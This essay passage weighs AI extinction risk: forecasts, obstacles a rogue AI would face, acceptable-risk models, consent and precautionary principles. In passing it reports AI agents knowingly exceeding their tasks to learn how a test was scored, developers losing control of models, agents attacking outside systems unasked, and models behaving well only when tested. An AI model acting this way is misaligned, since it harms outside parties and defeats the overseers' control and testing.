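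The academic literature gives them some support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold but unsubstantiated claims, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. They think nobody can prove or disprove these accounts of the future, only assess how plausible they are. But they searched for papers in September 2024, so the review doesn't cover evidence from the past two years, and much of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals.

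Forecasters do have a track record on a related question, how fast AI improves. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd found that he had underestimated it too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined forecasts from a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skill were mostly right.

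These results weaken low estimates that are based on expecting slow progress. They provide much less evidence about whether a highly capable AI would turn on people, since correctly predicting next year's test scores doesn't make someone a good judge of that. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about track records therefore still applies to this question, which matters most to the argument.

### What an AI would have to get past

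Some sceptics go further than calling the numbers unreliable. In Noema magazine in 2023, four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, argued that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but extremely unlikely. They reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, for example, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction of animals, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

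They write that when one species does destroy another, it does so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. They think AI would face obstacles on each route, and they call these obstacles checkpoints because people could notice the danger there and intervene.

An AI would have to be able to survive without people before it could compete with them for resources. People currently mine the metals, make the chips, run the power stations and lay the cables that AI depends on. Until machines could do all of that, a superintelligence would presumably see that it needed humans and try to preserve them. Richards and colleagues expect full automation to take a long time, since robotics advances more slowly than software. To kill people directly, an AI would need control of weapons of mass destruction, and governments can refuse to build weapons that it could operate alone. To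 damage the climate, it would need vastly more data centres, which people would have to build. An AI might trick people into helping it, but Richards and colleagues think software and education could protect people against manipulation, much as they do against email scams.

A path to extinction is less likely to be completed if it requires several steps. If it had five, each with an even chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of completing it would be about 3%. But other paths would add to the total probability of extinction. The steps may also be less of an obstacle than they look, because an AI able to manage the hardest would probably find the others easier.

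An AI's dependence on humans is a strong reason to doubt that it would kill everyone soon, but it offers less protection later. An AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive until it can replace them, and companies have a commercial reason to automate the work it needs them for. Each checkpoint also helps only if someone recognises it and is willing to stop. For a chip company, stopping might mean giving up a profitable factory because of what an AI could do years later. Training people to spot email scams seems a weak defence against a system that is much more persuasive than any human.

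Richards and colleagues also suspected that most AI researchers didn't really believe in the danger, since they wouldn't want the government to control AI research as tightly as it controls nuclear weapons research. This inference looks weaker now that more than half of the researchers in the survey Sandle reported want to slow or stop frontier development. But slowing development needn't involve controls as tight as those on nuclear weapons research.

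The time people would have at each checkpoint depends partly on how fast AI can improve itself. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement would cause explosive growth in intelligence. Good ideas tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. One slow step, such as building hardware or waiting for an experiment, can hold back everything else. Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in what computers can do.

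Self-improvement is less hypothetical than it was when Thorstad wrote. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) thinks AI's current abilities in programming, mathematics and research make it plausible that AI could design better AI, which could then do the same, but he says there are no clear frameworks for thinking about the likely results. Amodei attributes much of this year's faster progress to AI's own work. None of this refutes Thorstad, because progress could speed up for a few years and then run into the limits he describes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* similarly cautions that AI's discovery of better algorithms doesn't by itself demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration.

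Thorstad's argument is about speed, so it doesn't rule out superhuman AI. If he's right, people will probably have more warning, which makes the checkpoints more useful. If AI improves itself very quickly, it could pass several checkpoints before governments agree on how to respond to the first.

### What follows from not knowing

If nobody can estimate the probability of extinction reliably, low estimates are as doubtful as high ones. Richards and colleagues call extinction "extremely unlikely", but they also have no frequency, tested theory or track record to support that. Their view is a considered judgement, like Irving's. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons not to base a law on the difference between 5% and 10%, but those reasons don't show that the risk is close to zero, and a government that acts as if it were zero is also relying on an estimate.

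Ignorance doesn't justify a high number either. Richards and colleagues compare worrying about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. Such reasoning would let any imaginable catastrophe outweigh every ordinary concern. This is a good objection to someone who thinks the probability is one in a trillion and wants drastic action anyway. It is a weak objection to someone who thinks the probability is 10%, because that person takes precautions for the same reason people guard against house fires.

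Research counts as an extinction-level risk if nobody has shown that its chance of causing extinction is negligible, so classing it this way doesn't require choosing between 5% and 50%. Physicists had strong grounds for calling the colliders' risk negligible, but for superhuman AI the best reassurance so far is a list of obstacles that might hold and doubts about the speed of progress. These make a low estimate reasonable, but they don't show that the risk is negligible. How large a risk people should tolerate, and how to act without an agreed probability, are separate questions.

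### Evidence that would change a reasonable estimate

An observation should raise someone's estimate if it is more likely when the doom argument is sound than when it isn't. In the earlier example, the argument had a 50% chance of being sound and the total risk was 47.5%. Evidence three times as likely if the argument is sound would raise those figures to 75% and about 69%. Equally strong evidence against the argument would instead lower them to 25% and about 26%.

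A higher estimate would have strong support if models repeatedly tried to gain power or disable oversight when the information available to them indicated that nobody was watching, especially after training had removed such behaviour from ordinary tests. AI research that kept accelerating with hardly any human involvement would count against Thorstad's argument. Fully automated chip production, or weapons of mass destruction under AI control, would remove obstacles that Richards and colleagues' argument depends on.

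A lower estimate would be reasonable if researchers could use weaker models to predict the behaviour of much stronger ones when tempted to misbehave, and their predictions kept proving correct. Reliably finding goals that colleagues had secretly trained into a model would also support a lower estimate. If companies put ten times as much AI labour into research and the pace of progress barely changed, that would support Thorstad.

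Some common observations should hardly change anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction. No AI has killed everyone so far, but people on both sides of the debate expected this, since the systems so far have been too weak to do it. A model's good behaviour in a test it recognises is also weak evidence, since the model may be behaving well only because it is being tested.

The Hugging Face attack is more informative. The agents knowingly exceeded their tasks, which is somewhat more likely if capable AI tends to pursue goals in ways its developers don't want. But they were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored, so the attack is much weaker evidence that AI would try to take control from humanity. Such incidents seem to affect expert opinion. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey of American national security leaders by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think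 tank. The survey closed before the recent incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models, and the report's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is sure they would have influenced the results.

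## How much risk may be taken, and with whose consent

Häggström begins with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, a 1% risk of death means an average loss of about 210,000 minutes of life, far more than the five minutes saved.

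Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release a new AI model, and finds three differences. The passengers know the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable figure for AI. A new model could do much more good than the drive, but it could also kill eight billion people instead of four. The driver also asks for permission, which Altman does not. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

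That seems right for permission, and probably for the unknown odds too. The difference in stakes is less clear, because the possible loss has to be weighed against the possible gain. The passengers refuse partly because saving five minutes is worth so little. If one of them were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the canal, they might tell the driver to jump. People who would accept a large risk from AI tend to think humanity's situation is more like this second ride.

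### A limit borrowed from nuclear safety

The physicists who defended the RHIC collider calculated that its chance of destroying the Earth was at most 2 in 100 million, which is about a typical American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. Kent multiplied that bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thinks no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and guesses that most people would set the limit below about ten deaths. Álvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the bound, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent defends it by arguing that risk analysts normally treat the harm as growing at least in proportion to the number of deaths, and don't prefer a gamble to a certain loss with the same expected deaths.

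Kent then worked out what limit would be consistent with British policy on nuclear waste:

1. The policy does not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that would kill about five people.
2. That allows an average of 5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths a year.
3. Dividing by six billion people gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year on the risk of killing everyone, or one in a million billion.
4. If future people count equally, the limit is stricter. Ten billion people at a time, each living 100 years, for the billion years the Earth has left, would add up to 10¹⁷ lives. That is about ten million times as many as are alive now, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

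No AI company could show that its work meets even the looser of these limits, because the chance of a mistake in its safety argument would be far greater than 10⁻¹⁵. Kent acknowledges that his calculation leaves out an experiment's benefits, and that including them might justify a less strict limit. He also discusses the view that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural ones people already face. The largest well-understood natural risk of extinction is a giant asteroid impact, at about 1 in 100 million a year. A limit set at that level would allow ten million times as much risk as the nuclear policy.

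Kent insists that benefits can make a risk acceptable but not negligible. He thinks a negligible risk should have an expected number of deaths well below one, which means a probability of extinction well below one in several billion. By that standard, research with a one in a million chance of killing everyone carries an extinction-level risk, even if there are excellent reasons to go ahead with it.

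### The Faust parameter

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept. His own was 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson thinks that humanity faces many other existential threats, and that the hope of AI saving people from them is worth a 2% risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct this century without advanced AI. If AI would remove that danger, it would improve humanity's odds as long as its own extinction risk was below 10%. If AI would remove only a fifth of the danger, its own risk would have to be below about 2%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though it describes any such estimate as very speculative.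 This reasoning assumes that people have no safer way to reduce the other dangers and that waiting would not make AI much safer.

Häggström doesn't give a figure for his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He notes that even a one in a million chance of killing everyone would mean 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he doesn't treat that calculation as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to strange conclusions.

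He also warns against applying the 2% to each new model separately. If every release had a 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35.

| Risk per release | Total risk after 10 releases | After 35 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

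For the total risk to stay below 2% over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%. The totals in the table are calculated as if each release's risk were independent of the others. If the danger depends mostly on one shared uncertainty, such as whether a particular method of alignment works, then surviving the early releases is some evidence that later ones are safe too, and the total grows more slowly. That evidence is weaker if later models are much more capable than earlier ones.

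A limit on total risk also requires someone to add up the risk from every company. Several companies are releasing models, and none of them can tell how much of a shared 2% limit the others have already used.

### Growth against survival

The economist Charles Jones tried to calculate how much risk from AI is acceptable in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). In his first model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones made up the 1% to show how the trade-off works.

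The result depends on how much people value life compared with goods. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. In the model, another year of AI is worth the risk as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the extinction rate, which is 10% / 1% = 10. As people get richer, extra goods matter less and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

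How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more dollar, the ratio rises very slowly. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter, society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop when the ratio reaches five. The ratio is already higher than that, so society should never start running the AI.

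In his second model, society takes the whole risk once, when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk society should accept.

| Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a half | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| A quarter | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

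In the lower rows, unlimited wealth adds little to the value of a life. Jones's assumptions for the middle row imply a scale on which being dead scores 0, an average American life today scores 6, and a life of unlimited consumption scores 7. Risking a 6 to get a 7 makes sense only if the chance of death is below one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary economic growth would eventually deliver half of that gain without any AI, which lowers the limit to about 7%.

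Longer lives make a much bigger difference, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does. In the last column, AI raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Someone who rejects a 5% risk for more wealth might therefore accept a 25% risk for a longer life.

Jones doesn't claim to have found the right limit, and he names several things the model leaves out. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is worse. It also compares using AI with never using it, and leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. Houlden's (2024) extension of the model, also titled *The AI Dilemma*, looked at pauses. Its original results contained a coding error, and the corrected results include cases in which pausing is the best choice. It is also unclear whether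 the longer lives in the last column require superhuman AI, since narrower medical systems might deliver some of the same gains at much less risk.

For many AI researchers, whether the risk is acceptable would depend on that last column. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. In the middle row of the table, 10% is twice the acceptable risk if AI brings only growth, but about a third of the acceptable risk if AI also doubles life expectancy.

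### The deaths that delay would not prevent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies that everyone will die anyway if nobody builds it. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He compares it instead to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will certainly die soon without it. Axios observes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug, but Bostrom's patient would accept that risk from a drug if there were no other treatment.

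His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, their life expectancy is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

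This 97% depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. It would be about 44% for someone who expects the full 1,400 years but discounts future years at 3% annually, which gives most of them little weight.

In practice, people can also delay launching superhuman AI while researchers make it safer, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long they should wait. He finds that if the risk is already low, they should usually launch as soon as possible. At higher risks, the best delay is typically a few years. It is shorter if safety improves quickly, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falling, they should never launch.

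In these models, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than the share of people who would die while waiting, adjusted for the chance that the launch fails anyway. Bostrom assumes that 1 person in 40 dies each year, which fits an average of 40 years left to live. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. This rate is lower than 1 in 40 because people's risk of death is low when they are young and rises as they age. His assumption therefore makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be.

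The difference in death rates can change the best launch date by years. If the risk of extinction is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year, and there is no discounting, the best time to launch is in about five months with Bostrom's death rate and in about ten years with the actual one. The ten-year figure becomes somewhat shorter if we account for the ageing of the people who are waiting.

Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. He therefore often favours developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But because testing a superintelligence could itself be dangerous, much of the risk might come before the pause had done any good.

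### Whose lives and wishes count

Bostrom's calculation includes only people alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this surprising because Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom says openly that he is leaving future generations for later work, but Häggström worries that policymakers will use his conclusions anyway. Replying in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who is evidently Bostrom writes that, all things considered, he doesn't endorse counting only people alive now, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view.

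Including future people greatly changes the answer. One of Bostrom's older and more conservative estimates is that 10¹⁶ future people could live on Earth. If all of them count equally, a year's delay, with its 62 million deaths, would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by six in a billion. If only existing people count, the delay would have to reduce the risk by nearly one percentage point.

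Some people reject this reasoning because a person who never exists hasn't lost anything. Others, like Greaves, accept that future lives matter but think conscious AIs could live them. In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future makes society much more cautious if AI only makes people richer, but much less cautious if it also lengthens lives, because every later generation would benefit. If lives become twice as long and the future is discounted very little, the acceptable risk in the model rises above 90%.

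A strong case for caution doesn't require counting future people. Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ and Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths both exclude them. For existing people, the more important question may be whether they want the gamble. Häggström thinks most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom himself says that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He allows for this by giving later years of life less weight, but only modestly less.

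People's interests also differ. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the very poor have more to gain from an early launch, while young and healthy people lose less by waiting for a safer one. A 90-year-old with cancer and a healthy teenager could agree on every fact about AI and still want different launch dates. Choosing a formula for acceptable risk therefore means deciding whose interests come first, and AI companies currently make that decision without asking the people affected.

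### Why individual consent does not work

Medical research usually relies on informed consent, which means that participants learn about the risks and can refuse. Martin and Schinzinger, who first described engineering as a social experiment, wanted to extend this rule to new technology. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson pointed out that a patient who refuses an experimental drug affects only her own treatment, but if everyone exposed to a shared risk must agree to it, any one of them can block it, however great the benefits are for everyone else. If a project can go ahead despite refusals, people can't opt out, so in Hansson's view it is wrong to call the procedure informed consent.

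Van de Poel adds that people can't be properly informed about a technology whose risks nobody knows yet. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests, but they didn't make clear whether all its members would have to agree. If so, any one of them could still veto the experiment. Van de Poel doubts that agreement by a majority would still be informed consent.

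He proposes instead that democratically legitimate bodies should approve an experiment. Since a majority might then sacrifice a minority, he adds protections, including a right to withdraw and a fair distribution of the hazards. These would work reasonably well for a new kind of power station, because people who object could move away. They are much weaker against extinction, because nobody can withdraw from an experiment that might kill everyone on Earth, and the only protection left is a say in the decision.

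It is also unclear which body could give approval. The US Congress represents about 4% of the people an American company might put at risk. No parliament represents the whole world, and children and future generations can't vote. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a blanket ban, but thinks it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In his earlier paper, he says this would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well.

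This may be too demanding, since governments make many dangerous decisions without a worldwide vote. Nuclear weapons, for example, spread without one. But that is a weak defence of AI companies, because many people think the spread of nuclear weapons was wrong, and elected governments made at least some of those decisions. A vote in one country on AI research would not be full consent, but it would give the decision more legitimacy than if company executives made it alone.

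### The Statement on Superintelligence and the polls

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, makes a form of collective consent a condition for developing superintelligence. It calls for a ban that would end only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports going ahead.

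Requiring both makes sense. Scientists may be able to judge whether a system is safe, but they have no special authority to decide whether other people should live with its effects on their jobs and societies. The public has a better claim to decide that but can't check the engineering. However, the statement doesn't specify what share of scientists would make a consensus, or whether the public means Americans or everyone, so people who agree with it could later disagree about whether the ban should end.

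The institute also polled 2,000 American adults that month. About 64% thought that superhuman AI should either wait until it is proven safe and controllable or never be built, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. People who would welcome superintelligence as soon as it is safe gave the same answer as people who never want it, so the 64% includes both.

Wording affects such results. In 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and between 58% and 61% supported it, depending on how YouGov phrased the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used more neutral wording and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Supporters still outnumbered opponents, but by a smaller margin than in YouGov's polling.

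These polls suggest that American AI companies don't have public consent to build superintelligence as fast as they can, but the polls don't show what risk the public would accept. To learn that, a pollster would have to ask people to compare a stated chance of extinction with a stated benefit, such as a cure for a disease that someone in their family has. Even then, a few minutes' thought about an unfamiliar question is a poor substitute for the public debate Häggström wants.

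### When the most optimistic developer decides

Without a collective decision, any capable developer can go ahead alone. In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the resulting problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges independently whether it is a good idea, the action tends to happen more often than it should. This is true even if they all mean well, because it takes only one person who is too optimistic.

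Suppose five companies could each build a system that is too dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one builds it. With ten companies, that rises to 65%. If the five companies followed a majority vote, the system would be built only if at least three of them made the same mistake, and the chance of that is less than 1%.

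Voting helps this much only if the companies' mistakes are independent. If all five rely on the same flawed safety test, they will probably be wrong together. The companies also aren't neutral judges, because each could make a fortune by being first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* raises the related worry that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. An older executive who hopes AI will cure ageing might be an example.

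The same arithmetic also counts against vetoes. If a system is safe and worth building, but any of five companies can block it and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks it. With thousands of vetoes, someone would almost certainly object, which is Hansson's problem with individual consent. But a wrongly blocked project can usually go ahead later, while extinction is permanent. That is a reason to make blocking such a project easier than approving it, although Bostrom would point out that the loss from delay is also permanent for people who die waiting.

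Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position share their information, treat other people's restraint as evidence that their own judgment may be wrong, or defer to the group. An AI company could do the first two without waiting for a law. But its investors may not want it to hold back if they expect a rival to go ahead.

### The charge against utilitarians

So far the worry has been that a developer might misjudge the risk. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, fears that some developers might judge the risk correctly and still accept it, because they care about something other than human survival.

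Hendrycks criticises total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the sum of wellbeing across all beings that can feel, whatever their species. If AIs could be conscious, and could turn electricity into happiness more efficiently than humans can, the best outcome by this view might be a universe full of happy AIs with few humans or none. Hendrycks says that many people in AI companies hold or lean towards this view, often through the effective altruism movement. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in control, and utilitarians inside a company deciding that obeying the vote would sacrifice too much future happiness. They might then release AIs that could take over, even at some risk of human extinction.

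The evidence that people in the industry think this way is weak. Hendrycks cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, but this is one person's impression, not a survey. Other evidence, such as who has shared a house with or married whom, shows little more than that people in a small field know each other. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he worries about which they would choose if they couldn't have both guaranteed human survival and the greatest possible wellbeing.

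Utilitarians have a good reply. An AI that escaped human control might not care about anyone's happiness, including that of other AIs, as the orthogonality thesis implies. Utilitarians therefore have a strong reason to solve alignment first. Effective altruists were also among the first to warn about extinction from AI, largely because they cared about people who might live in the future. An uncomfortable conclusion doesn't prove that impartiality is wrong, since slave owners would have found its conclusions uncomfortable too.

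Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, under which people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. The theory makes sense of a parent's love for a child and does not imply that humanity should be replaced. But people often feel more connected to those of their own nation or race, and the theory needs to explain why that wouldn't justify caring less about everyone else.

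The reply about alignment is less convincing if developers come to believe that their AIs are wise and kind, because they might then see handing over control as a moral duty and public opposition as an obstacle. A developer could also overrule the public without being a utilitarian or caring about the happiness of AIs. Bostrom argues for moving quickly to save the lives of people who already exist, and a developer convinced by this could take the same gamble without asking them.

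## Precautionary principles and what they require

Many environmental treaties include a precautionary principle, a rule that allows or requires protective action against a serious threat before anyone has proved the threat. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for such rules is that officials often ignored early warnings for lack of scientific proof. By the time scientists had linked asbestos to lung disease, for instance, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Conclusive proof of an extinction threat would come only from the extinction itself.

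### One structure, many rules

People who cite "the" precautionary principle in debates about AI may have different rules in mind. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that each of these rules specifies three things: how bad the harm must be, how well supported the threat must be, and what people must then do.

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration comes from a 1992 United Nations conference. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists produced the Wingspread statement at a meeting in 1998. Sunstein proposed his Anti-Catastrophe Principle in the book *Laws of Fear*, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies it to AI. The strictest rule comes from *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* by Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014).

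| Principle | How bad the harm must be | How well supported the threat must be | What people must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Full scientific certainty is unnecessary | Not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Harm to human health or the environment | Some causes and effects may remain unproven | Take precautions, make the activity's supporters prove their case, and decide openly and democratically |
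| Sunstein | Catastrophe | People face a possible catastrophe but can't assign it a probability | Keep a large margin of safety, by the cheapest effective means |
| Taleb and colleagues | Ruin that is worldwide and permanent, such as extinction | A suspected risk, without near-certainty that the activity is safe | Not do it |

Rio's rule bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but it leaves open how much they must do. If governments extended it to AI, they could comply by making companies report dangerous incidents while frontier research continued at full speed. Under the Wingspread statement, a developer would have to supply evidence of safety, and under Taleb's rule it would have to stop until that evidence was nearly conclusive. People who agree that AI calls for precaution can therefore still disagree widely about policy.

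The parts of a precautionary principle also affect one another. The economist Alan Randall argues that people should act on weaker evidence when the remedy is likely to produce more evidence. Compulsory testing of AI models would qualify. So would a pause that researchers used to learn something, and that learning is also what gives a pause option value.

### Gardiner's four conditions

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower and more exact version of the precautionary principle. It builds on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Because maximin doesn't take probabilities into account, it can lead to absurd choices. Suppose one option yields 7 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, while another yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, because 6 is better than 5. If good conditions are 99% likely, that means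 accepting an average of about 7 instead of about 15.

Gardiner therefore borrows conditions from the philosopher John Rawls and applies maximin only when all four hold:

1. People have no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very unreliable ones.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
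4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday example. For AI, the relevant choice is between halting frontier research and continuing towards superhuman AI.

Published estimates of the chance of extinction run from under 1% to 70%, so the probabilities do seem unreliable. But the case for precaution may not depend on that. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) compares two reasons for concentrating on the worst case: people don't know the odds, or they want to avoid risk even when they do. Buchak thinks avoiding risk is the better foundation. If so, a well-established 5% chance of extinction could also justify precaution.

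The most disputed of the four conditions is that people care little about the gains. In Jones's model, longer lives can justify a much larger risk than extra wealth does, and someone with a fatal illness may care about little except living longer. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Extinction is an obvious candidate, but anyone who accepts Bostrom's comparison with a heart operation evidently thinks that a long enough life could be worth the risk.

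Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be an unacceptable result of continuing the research. However, Gardiner's rule also assumes that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable outcome, and a halt might not. If only one country stops, others may still build superhuman AI, perhaps less carefully. A worldwide halt would prevent that while it lasted, but it would leave humanity exposed to the other existential threats that Aaronson hopes AI could remove. Gardiner's rule therefore supports a worldwide halt much more strongly than a unilateral one.

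Some people in the industry deny that the threat is realistic. Druzin and colleagues quote the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed a California AI safety bill and listed "computer models spun out of control" among "imagined threats" with no basis in reality. OpenAI's agents have since attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Extinction is still hypothetical, but loss of control is now much harder to dismiss as fantasy.

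Steel (2014), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, doubts that Gardiner's rule is much use even where it applies. If a precaution requires very little sacrifice and is certain to avert a possible catastrophe, many other decision rules recommend it too. The rule offers little guidance for harder cases, where precautions require large sacrifices or might fail. AI is such a case, because people disagree about how much they would give up by stopping research and whether stopping would keep them safe. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 paper, goes further, arguing that precaution consists of varied practices and lacks the common core that Gardiner looks for.

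### The argument from ruin

Taleb and colleagues argue that no gain, however large, can justify a risk of ruin. Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses all his money and can't keep betting, or a species goes extinct.

Taleb and colleagues start their argument with repetition, as Häggström does in his warning about successive AI releases. If an act has a one in ten thousand chance of causing ruin, the total risk is about 1% after 100 repetitions, 63% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 50,000. Each gamble may look reasonable by itself, but the reason for taking it also applies to the next one. They conclude that wherever there is a genuine risk of total ruin, people should act as if the ruin were inevitable.

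Häggström concludes only that a limit on the risk of each release can be far too loose. This doesn't make ruin inevitable, because the total risk can stay low if each step is safer than the last. If the first step carried a 1% risk and each later step carried half the risk of the one before, the total would stay just under 2% however many steps followed. Frontier research would follow that pattern only if safety improved faster than the models became dangerous. People can also stop after a few steps, though companies that profit from each one may find that difficult.

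Taleb and colleagues add that the harm of ruin is infinite because it is permanent. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Taken literally, this argument also counts against a pause. If there is any chance that AI would have saved humanity from another cause of extinction, pausing has an infinite expected harm too, so comparing expected harms can't settle whether to pause.

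"The Precautionary Principle", by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, treats extinction as an infinite harm, which would rule out any action with even a tiny chance of causing it. The paper partly avoids this by treating some risks as practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations every day for three billion years. But natural risks such as asteroid impacts aren't quite zero. It would be simpler to call extinction enormously bad rather than infinitely bad. Kent's estimate of 10¹⁷ future lives is finite, and it would still justify strict limits on research that might cause extinction.

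Their rule applies only to harm that could spread around the world and allow no recovery. They exclude small-scale nuclear power, because scientists have studied its dangers thoroughly and an accident would do only local damage. They include genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants in ways nobody could reverse.

If Häggström is right about what superhuman AI could do and what goals it might have, it would meet both conditions, because software crosses borders more easily than seeds do and extinction is irreversible. Theoretical work and small trials don't meet them. A training run in a sealed computing environment is more like a small reactor, as long as the seal holds, but the incidents of 2026 show that companies can't assume it will.

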